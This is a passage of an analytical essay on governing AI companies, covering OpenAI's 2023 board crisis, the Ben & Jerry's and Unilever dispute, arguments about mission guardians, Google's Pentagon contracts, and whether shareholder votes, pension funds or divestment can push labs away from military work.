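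Microsoft was also afraid of losing OpenAI. GeekWire reports that Nadella called the decision to invest a "one-way door". In a 2022 email he had worried that Microsoft would become the next IBM and OpenAI the next Microsoft. By 2023 Microsoft had invested $13 billion, and Nadella testified that his responsibility was to Microsoft's shareholders, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). Microsoft had no limited partners, but in the crisis it wanted much the same thing as Thrive.

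In court, the witnesses talked mostly about honesty when explaining why the board acted, whereas early reports had described a fight between people who wanted to release products quickly and people who feared AI. Sutskever said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported. At other directors' request, he had written a report accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment ill-suited to developing AI safely.

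Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). She also said he had once wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the company's internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, *OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff About Sam Altman*, 2026). Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he hadn't been trying to deceive the board. Honesty and safety are hard to separate here because directors can't judge whether a model is safe to release if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them.

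Sutskever told the court that he reversed himself because he thought the turmoil would destroy OpenAI. The directors probably had the legal right to let that happen, but it would have done little for their mission. Most of the staff would have continued the same research at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could have stopped them.

### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and made left-wing causes part of the brand. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to leave the social mission and the integrity of the brand to an independent board. Nine of the eleven seats belonged to directors who chose their own successors, and Unilever filled the other two. Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive.

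The two sides kept their quarrels private for about twenty years. The independent directors say that in 2008 they persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, on which the local economy depended. If so, they protected part of the mission at Unilever's expense without a public fight.

In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's directors decided not to renew Avi Zinger's licence because they opposed sales in the occupied Palestinian territories. Zinger had made and sold the ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s. Israeli law doesn't let a company sell in some places under Israeli control and refuse to sell in others, so he couldn't stop supplying only the settlements. The chief executive, a Unilever appointee, added a line to the announcement saying that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The directors told NBC that they had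 not agreed to this.

#### What it cost Unilever

At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's shares or bonds, mostly under laws against boycotting Israel. New York's fund sold $111 million of shares. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) puts the total at almost $1 billion. Unilever also faced lawsuits in the United States and Israel.

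Its share price fell too, but the cause is much less clear. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value very quickly, and Gioino puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. But Unilever published disappointing results in the same week as the announcement, and a news report that Fried and Reiter cite attributed the fall to rising commodity prices. Unilever's failed bid for the consumer business of the drug company GSK, which became public in January 2022, also upset investors. The boycott may have made the fall worse, but the states' sales came to less than 1% of the company's value of about $150 billion. Neither source compares Unilever with similar companies in the days before the results came out, which would be necessary to isolate the boycott's effect.

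The departure of Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, is just as hard to attribute to the boycott. The activist investor Nelson Peltz urged Jope to end it in late 2021 and joined Unilever's board the following July. Jope announced his retirement in September 2022. By then the GSK bid had damaged his standing, and another prominent investor had complained that Unilever cared more about social causes than about performance.

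#### The reversal and the separation

The directors' attempt to end Zinger's sales led Unilever to give him the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. Unilever did this in June 2022, before his licence ran out.

Still, the directors did win something. Zinger didn't get the English brand name, and after the directors sued, Unilever agreed to pay $5 million to human-rights and humanitarian groups. In 2023 it also promised to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or for the benefit of the farmers who grow them. But Unilever rejected the first charities chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. In 2024 the directors sued again, alleging among other things that Unilever hadn't kept its promise about the almonds.

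Unilever announced in March 2024 that it would separate its whole ice cream business, and completed the split in December 2025. Fried and Reiter suspect that Unilever partly wanted to get away from the directors. But the business included larger brands such as Magnum, and Unilever presented the split as part of a plan to improve its growth, so the dispute was probably not the main reason.

The new owner, The Magnum Ice Cream Company, immediately imposed a nine-year term limit that removed Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the company's code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court for permission to challenge the changes.

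### The case against mission guardians

Fried and Reiter use these two episodes to argue that mission guardians can be worse than useless. They use the term only for people who choose their own successors and can override investors who bought shares to make money, at a company whose mission conflicts sharply with profit.

They know of only three such companies: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Patagonia and Bosch don't count because they have no outside investors. Hershey doesn't count either, because the trust that controls it exists to fund a school and so has as much interest in profits as any shareholder.

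Fried and Reiter think guardians can do too much, though critics usually worry that they will do too little because investors, founders and staff will wear them down. Nobody can replace guardians who judge badly, and bonuses can't reward good judgement because nobody can measure how much a company has benefited humanity. Fried and Reiter think the guardians at both companies harmed or endangered investors and set back their own mission. Murati and Sutskever, whom Fried and Reiter count among OpenAI's more safety-minded leaders, later left to start rival labs.

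Their remedy is to let a large majority of investors dismiss the guardians, which they call a "kill switch". They expect investors to use it only against guardians who behave unreasonably, and the threat of it to keep most guardians reasonable. "I expect the guardians will back off," Fried told Gioino. Fried discloses serving as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

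#### Who has the switch at Anthropic now?

When Fried and Reiter finished the paper in May 2026, they understood that an undisclosed majority of Anthropic's stockholders could end the Long-Term Benefit Trust. They noted that the co-founders might be able to block such a vote, but presumed that a listing would dilute the co-founders' stakes and make that harder.

The listing in November had the opposite effect. As Mowshowitz concluded, the founders and employees can now overrule the trust if they act together, and outside investors can hardly do so without them.

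This weakens the argument for Anthropic. Fried and Reiter wanted the people who lose money from the guardians' mistakes to be able to remove them. The founders and employees own shares, so they too would dislike a pointless sacrifice, but they also have their own jobs and leaders to protect. Fried and Reiter also predicted that few companies would choose guardians whom investors can't remove. Anthropic's trust now nearly fits that description, and investors still bought a record amount of the company's stock.

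### How far the two cases support the argument

Three companies are a small sample, and Fried and Reiter don't claim that guardians always fail. The three have had guardians for a combined total of about 35 years and have had two public crises in that time. Ordinary boards also dismiss popular chief executives and fight with large shareholders, and the paper doesn't compare how often they do so with how often guardians do. Ben & Jerry's directors worked with Unilever for two decades before the boycott, and any good they did in private wouldn't have made the news.

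The harm at OpenAI is also uncertain. Investors could have lost everything, but three months later the company was worth nearly three times as much as a year earlier. OpenAI may have become less safe because Murati and Sutskever left, but Sutskever had been unhappy with Altman for a year and might have left anyway. If Altman had been misleading the directors, leaving him in charge had risks too.

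OpenAI's board might also have done better if it had explained itself. It had Sutskever's report, but employees and Microsoft heard only that Altman hadn't been candid. Murati's testimony supports part of the directors' case, and if she had said the same things publicly in 2023, fewer of her colleagues might have signed the letter. But a good explanation wouldn't have restored the value of employees' shares. Fried and Reiter could reply that people who are accountable to nobody get little practice at explaining themselves.

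Their remedy has a more serious problem. They say most investors wouldn't dismiss guardians when humanity was really in danger, but nobody can be sure of the danger at the time. Suppose trustees think a new model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, while shareholders think the chance is 0.1%. The shareholders would sincerely regard a delay as unreasonable and vote the trustees out. Trustees who expected this would probably not try to delay the model. Fried and Reiter accept that a removal power makes guardians more likely to do too little. That may suit investors, but the public might reasonably prefer guardians who sometimes go too far.

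OpenAI's employees already had something close to a veto over the board in 2023. When the board fired Sam Altman, about 91% of them threatened to leave, and the board gave way within two days of the threat. A formal rule might have deterred the directors from firing him, or made the outcome less chaotic, but it wouldn't have given the employees more power.

#### A kinder view of Ben & Jerry's board

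Van den Hoek (2025), a law student at New York University, reached a more favourable verdict on the same ice cream company in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*. Van den Hoek found that the independent board had been "surprisingly resilient" in preserving the social mission because its members controlled their own seats, and that contractual promises and OpenAI's cap on investors' returns had been much weaker protections.

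van den Hoek and the Harvard scholars disagree partly because they measure success differently. van den Hoek asks whether the mission survived under a corporate owner, and for more than twenty years much of it did. Fried and Reiter ask what the directors achieved in their biggest fight and what it cost investors.

van den Hoek published in spring 2025, before Magnum forced the directors out, and the removals weaken the finding considerably. A board that chooses its own members isn't very durable if a new owner can rewrite the rules about who may serve. If a court reinstates the directors, van den Hoek's view will look better again.

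### Would friendlier shareholders have helped?

OpenAI's directors already controlled the company, so sympathetic investors couldn't have protected them with votes. The investors could have offered to go ahead with the purchase of employees' shares at the agreed price, whoever was chief executive. That would have calmed some of the staff, but buying just 1% of the company at the February valuation would have cost $800 million, more than FTX put into Anthropic. Employees would still have cared about the value of the shares they kept, and those loyal to Altman might have left anyway.

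It would have mattered more if OpenAI's largest investor had not been a technology company that could hire all of its staff. But Google or another rival might have made the same offer, and no investor's goodwill could have prevented that. To hold out, the directors needed the staff on their side, or at least enough computing power from a supplier that wasn't trying to hire those employees.

It isn't obvious what a mission-aligned shareholder would have wanted at Ben & Jerry's. The states that sold Unilever's securities acted on political principle, not to press for higher returns, and their principles were opposed to those of Ben & Jerry's directors. An investor who admired the company's support for small farms might also have opposed the boycott. Investors protect a mission only if they agree with the people charged with it about the particular decision, and Unilever's shareholders had never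 committed to any view on Israel.

Sympathetic owners would have mattered most to Ben & Jerry's in 2000, when Unilever bought it. The company had avoided venture capital in its early years, and in 1984 it raised $750,000 for a new factory by selling shares only to people in Vermont, a sympathetic group of investors. By 1999 the share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, and buyers were interested. The founders still had voting control through a special class of shares, so they could presumably have blocked the sale. Van den Hoek thinks the sale "sealed its fate", because from then on the mission depended on what the directors could get from an owner that didn't share it.

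## Can shareholders and pension funds make AI companies refuse military work?

In 2018 Google gave up a military AI contract because its employees objected. Under the contract, part of Project Maven, the Pentagon used Google's machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. Several thousand employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google should not be "in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. That June Google announced it would let the contract lapse. It also published AI principles, which included a promise not to build weapons but left it free to do other work for the armed forces.

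Google gave up little revenue by refusing the contract, which was reportedly worth between $9 million and $15 million at a time when the company's yearly revenue was more than $100 billion. Shareholders played no visible part in the decision. Since then, some of them have tried to influence Google's military work by voting at the annual meetings of its parent company, Alphabet. Campaigners have also begun to pressure pension funds that invest in private labs through venture capital.

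### Google's return to military work

Alphabet dropped its promises about weapons and surveillance tools in February 2025, as Zevin Asset Management's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation Pursuant to Rule 14a-6(g)* (2026) recounts. Zevin, a Boston investment firm, objects that Alphabet replaced a firm limit with case-by-case judgement and that the new charters of two board committees no longer mention civil and human rights.

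In April 2026 hundreds of employees urged Pichai to keep Google's AI out of the Pentagon's classified work. Google announced a classified contract within days. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with such agreements, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The others included OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX.

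*我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a BBC report, describes the terms of Google's contract. The Pentagon may use Google's models for any lawful government purpose, but not for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Google therefore accepted much the same clause that Anthropic had refused, with a looser version of Anthropic's two limits. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind in October, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto what the Pentagon does with its AI.

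Some employees had tried hard to prevent the deal. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes lobbying Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Senior managers insisted that Google wouldn't give in, but it then signed the deal. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after the announcement, and resigned in October over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries.

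Google's employees may have failed in 2026 because fewer of them signed than in 2018. The Pentagon had also just tried to cut off much of Anthropic's business, which made refusing look far more expensive than it had in 2018. With so many rivals willing to take military contracts, a refusal by Google would have done less to limit what the military could buy. Any of these could explain the difference, or Google's leaders may have changed their minds.

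### What Alphabet's shareholders voted on

At Alphabet's 2025 meeting, some shareholders asked for an independent report on how the company checks whether its military and surveillance customers contribute to human rights harms in conflict zones. The proposal's wording appears in *Report on Human Rights Risks in Conflict-Affected and High-Risk Areas*, an entry in a database maintained by PRI, a UN-backed investor network.

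In June 2026, five weeks after the Pentagon named Google as a supplier, Zevin asked for a report on gaps in Alphabet's control over customers' and users' data, including how those gaps could help governments with surveillance and targeting. Zevin's argument was largely about the Pentagon, American immigration enforcement and Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. But Alphabet listed the proposal as one about "data privacy", so some supporters may not have been thinking about weapons.

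Both proposals lost heavily, and neither would have required Google to refuse anything. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together controlled 52.7% of Alphabet's votes in 2026 because they hold most of its Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. They could have defeated either proposal even if every other shareholder had supported it.

Alphabet doesn't publish voting results by share class, but *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) explains how to estimate outside shareholders' votes by assuming that every Class B share voted with the board and subtracting those votes. In 2025 there were about 856 million Class B shares with 8.56 billion votes, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2025 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2025). Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2025) records 11.91 billion votes against the report on conflict zones, so on that assumption about 3.35 billion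 came from outside shareholders. Another 562 million votes were in favour and 45 million were abstentions, so outside support was 562 ÷ (562 + 3,351 + 45), or about 14%.

The table applies the same method to several proposals, using the vote counts in Alphabet's *2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders* (2026). Votes are in millions.

| Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Support | Estimated support without Class B |
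|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on customers in conflict zones (2025) | 562 | 11,909 | 45 | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Human rights assessment of AI-driven advertising (2025) | 1,784 | 10,696 | 36 | 14.3% | 45.1% |
| Zevin's report on data and government use (2026) | 744 | 11,588 | 39 | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| Report on the data used to train AI (2026) | 1,511 | 10,807 | 53 | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| One vote for every share (2026) | 3,847 | 8,503 | 20 | 31.1% | 95.9% |

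These estimates are upper bounds. If some Class B shares didn't vote, or voted in favour, outside support was lower.

More than 80% of the outside votes on the military-use proposals were against or abstentions, so the founders' extra votes weren't the only reason the proposals failed. Outside shareholders don't always follow the board. They voted almost unanimously to abolish the founders' extra votes, and nearly half supported the proposal on advertising. The Danish pension fund AkademikerPension filed the advertising proposal with a Canadian church pension plan and nine other shareholders, according to Schelde's *Alphabet 2025 Annual Meeting of Stockholders Statement on Proposal Number 12* (2025).

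Some shareholders presumably think Google should work with the military. Others may dislike the work but doubt that another report would change it. Many funds also take advice from firms such as Glass Lewis, which recommends how to vote at thousands of companies. Glass Lewis advised clients to vote against the 2025 proposal for a report on conflict zones but in favor of one vote per share.

The founders' votes also make it harder to try again. American rules let a company leave a repeat proposal off the ballot if it won less than 5% the first time. The 2025 proposal won perhaps 14% of the outside vote, but the official figure, which includes the founders' votes, was 4.5%. This may be one reason Zevin's proposal the next year was about data.

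Average support for shareholder proposals on AI at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Many proposals never reach a vote. In 2025 Amazon asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to let it exclude twelve proposals, and SEC staff agreed to only five. In 2026 the SEC stopped reviewing such requests, and none of the seven proposals that Amazon wanted to exclude went to a vote.

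### Pension funds behind the private labs

Outsiders can't usually file proposals at a private company, so campaigners have looked at where AI companies' money comes from. In 2026 the research group Empower and several partners, including the shareholder advocacy group Open MIC, identified 32 companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whose generative AI had current or potential military uses. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, another partner, reports that at least 182 pension funds, 79 public and 103 private, had put money into companies developing high-risk AI.

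Open MIC's *Anthropic and Washington* describes all 32 companies as privately held, while the longer briefing says only that many are. Some have since gone public, including Anthropic and xAI's owner, SpaceX. Their shareholders may eventually be able to file proposals like those at Alphabet, but the founders would be able to outvote them, as Alphabet's founders can.

The briefing shows that the pension funds are exposed, but not how much each has invested. Most probably own very little of any one lab. If a pension fund supplies 5% of a venture fund's money, and the venture fund owns 1% of a lab, the pension fund indirectly owns 0.05% of the lab. The briefing also defines military use broadly, including companies that have only positioned their products for future military customers.

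#### What a limited partner can ask for

A pension fund that invests as a limited partner doesn't choose the companies, but before committing money it can negotiate with the general partners for a side letter, a contract that gives one investor special terms. Limited partners already use these to reduce fees or exclude whole industries, and some win the right to stay out of particular deals.

The briefing recommends several requests for military AI:

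- The general partners check for human rights risks before they invest, and keep checking afterwards.
- They report regularly on their companies' military customers and on products with both civilian and military uses.
- They avoid companies that cross agreed red lines, or sell their shares if a company crosses one later.
- The companies they back keep civilian data separate from military data.

Some pension funds worry that they could lose their legal protection as limited partners if they interfere in how a fund is run, but according to the briefing, asking for safeguards isn't the same as taking control. Another worry is that a popular venture fund will raise money from other investors instead. The briefing argues that pension funds underestimate their bargaining power, and that general partners would find it harder to refuse if several investors asked for the same thing.

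Investor pressure may work on a young defence start-up with few other backers, but it seems much less promising for the leading labs. OpenAI closed a $122 billion round in March 2026, according to City AM's *British pensions are about to bankroll the American tech revolution*. A venture fund with 1% of such a company can't make it refuse a contract. The fund can promise to sell its shares, or not to buy any, but then somebody else will own them.

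Timing is also a problem because limited partners commit their money years in advance. A pension fund that committed to a ten-year venture fund in 2020 could hardly have foreseen that one of the venture fund's companies would be negotiating over autonomous weapons in 2026.

#### Which way outside backers push

Limited partners create the ordinary pressure for returns, but they can also push for restraint. Pension funds in Norway and Switzerland have sold shares in makers of controversial weapons and, later, in technology companies that serve the defence industry, such as Palantir. The London borough of Tower Hamlets divested its pension fund from companies that campaigners accuse of involvement in war crimes. According to one briefing, such decisions usually followed long campaigns by the funds' members.

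Two foundations with small stakes in Anthropic, Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation, also publicly supported its refusal of the Pentagon's terms. Omidyar Network's Mike Kubzansky called the refusal "our investment thesis in action", according to ImpactAlpha's *In a dangerous world, impact investors look for the alpha*. Anthropic's founders had already made the decision, so his support isn't evidence that the foundations influenced it.

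Public pension funds can also press AI companies to accept military work. The American states that sold Unilever's securities over the Ben & Jerry's boycott were also acting on principle. A state whose politicians support the Pentagon might well tell its pension fund to punish a lab for turning down military work. Giving limited partners more say over military AI would therefore help those who want labs to refuse only if most of the money belongs to people who agree with them.

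### Does selling the shares do anything?

When ethical investors sell a company's shares, other investors have to hold more of them and want a slightly higher return for the extra risk. The share price therefore falls, and the company's cost of capital rises because it has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount of money.

Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen worked out how large this effect is in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2025). It depends on how much money divests, how much of the market it avoids and how closely the avoided companies move with the rest. If the avoided shares are about as volatile as the market as a whole, a simple version of this kind of model gives

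rise in cost of capital = market premium × avoided share of the market × (divesting wealth ÷ remaining wealth) × (1 − correlation²)

The market premium is the extra yearly return investors expect from shares over safe assets. The correlation matters because investors will readily swap one company for another that behaves similarly. If the two groups' returns were perfectly correlated, the last term would be zero and divestment would have no effect.

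Berk and van Binsbergen estimated that existing ethical investing shifts companies' cost of capital by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, too little to change what companies do. They also couldn't detect any effect on the cost of capital when a company's ethical status changed. They concluded that investors who want to change a company should own shares in it and vote them.

Suppose a lab is worth $1.5 trillion and makes up 2% of the market. Investors with a tenth of all wealth refuse to own it, the market premium is 6% and the correlation is 0.7. The cost of capital then rises by

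6% × 0.02 × (0.1 ÷ 0.9) × (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.007 percentage points

Four days before its annual meeting, Alphabet announced a plan to raise $80 billion by selling shares (Alphabet, 2026). An increase of this size would cost Alphabet about $5 million a year on the $80 billion.

The effect of a boycott is somewhat larger than it looks, because a higher cost of capital lowers the price of all the lab's existing shares. If the lab's cost of capital is 4 percentage points above its long-run growth rate, its value would fall by about 0.17%, or $2.6 billion. That is slightly more than the roughly $2 billion of value that Anthropic stood to lose with its Pentagon contract. In theory, a big enough boycott could make it worthwhile to refuse a small contract. But investors with a tenth of the world's wealth would have to agree about military AI and promise to buy back in once the lab had refused. If the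 lab could earn $5 billion a year from the military, that business would be worth $100 billion at 20 times revenue, and the same boycott would make no difference.

#### Evidence that divestment matters more, or backfires

Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen dispute that other investors step in so easily. In *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (2021), they estimated that moving one dollar into the stock market raises its total value by about five dollars, because many funds have fixed rules about how much stock to hold. Divestment would have a larger effect if single companies behaved the same way. But investors can switch between companies more easily than they can move in or out of shares altogether, so the effect on one lab should be weaker.

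*Can Finance Save the World?* (2022), by Daniel Green and Boris Vallee, found clearer effects when banks stopped lending to the coal industry. Coal companies whose banks adopted such policies borrowed less, and coal power plants were more likely to close. Many coal companies relied on a few banks and couldn't easily replace them. A popular lab can replace its shareholders much more easily. Its cloud suppliers are more like the coal companies' banks, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do military work themselves.

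Divestment could even make a lab more willing to take military contracts. Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue found in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* that heavily polluting companies tended to pollute more when their cost of capital rose. These companies relied on their existing business because they couldn't afford long-term investments in cleaner production. A lab short of money may likewise find it harder to turn down a government customer.

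### Do votes and private meetings work better?

In *Exit versus Voice* (2022), Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales concluded that shareholder voting leads to the best result for society if most investors care even slightly about other people, while selling shares does so only if nearly everyone cares a great deal.

Suppose a company has a million equal shareholders and could prevent $120 million of harm by giving up $100 million of profit. Each shareholder would lose $100, and society would gain a net $20 million. A shareholder who gives other people's welfare only 1% of the weight of their own would value that gain at $200,000, so they would give up the $100 if their vote decided the matter. If they sold their shares instead, the price would hardly move and the harm would continue. This reasoning differs from the earlier theory of Hart and Zingales, in which small shareholders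 feel responsible for only a small part of the harm.

Whether shareholders can make an AI company refuse military work depends on who holds the votes. At Alphabet, two founders hold a majority, and at Anthropic the seven co-founders do. All the other shareholders could oppose work on autonomous weapons and still lose the vote. Persuading the founders could therefore be a better use of effort than organising the other shareholders.

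Voting also depends on shareholders agreeing about what is harmful. In Broccardo, Hart and Zingales's model, everyone knows the size of the harm, but in reality people sincerely disagree about whether AI makes war more or less brutal. The votes at Alphabet suggest that most outside shareholders either don't object to military work or don't think it is their business. The model shows that selling shares works better than voting if most investors are entirely selfish, though in that case neither usually gives the best result. This is discouraging for anyone trying to keep a lab out of military work, because the investors who object are too few to win a vote and probably too few to affect the share price.

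#### Private engagement

Investors can also meet a company's managers privately to ask for changes. Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li studied this in *Active Ownership* (2015), using the confidential records of a large asset manager. Between 1999 and 2009, the firm made 2,152 attempts to change something at 613 American companies, from climate policy to how the board worked. About 18% succeeded, typically after two or three rounds of contact over a year and a half.

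In the year after a successful engagement began, the company's shares outperformed comparable ones by about 7%. Unsuccessful attempts made no difference to the price. The changes may not have caused the higher returns, since companies that are already improving may find it easier to agree to requests. But the result suggests that the changes cost shareholders little, unlike a lab's refusal of a profitable contract.

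The 18% success rate is probably too optimistic for military AI. The asset manager chose its targets and could focus on companies where it expected to succeed. Many of its requests were for better disclosure or governance, which companies can grant without giving up revenue. A lab may also grow so quickly that an investor who was important when talks began might be irrelevant when they end a year and a half later.

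Some of the findings should still apply. Investors' attempts to change companies succeeded more often when the company worried about its reputation and had the means to make the change, and investors did better on social and environmental issues when they worked together. The leading labs care a lot about their reputation with researchers and customers. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, the number of Americans uninstalling ChatGPT rose by 295% after OpenAI signed with the Pentagon. Without knowing how many people usually uninstall it, we can't tell whether this was more than a tiny fraction of its users.

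Investors are more likely to succeed when they ask for less than a refusal of military work. After press reports that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance, Microsoft cut the unit off from some services, saying it was enforcing its existing terms, but kept working with armed forces. Google shareholders could similarly ask that Google have the right to check how the Pentagon uses its models, or to withdraw them if the Pentagon breaks the agreed limits. Kirsch's main complaint was that Google seemed to have no such control, and Google would sacrifice much less to get it than to give up the contract.
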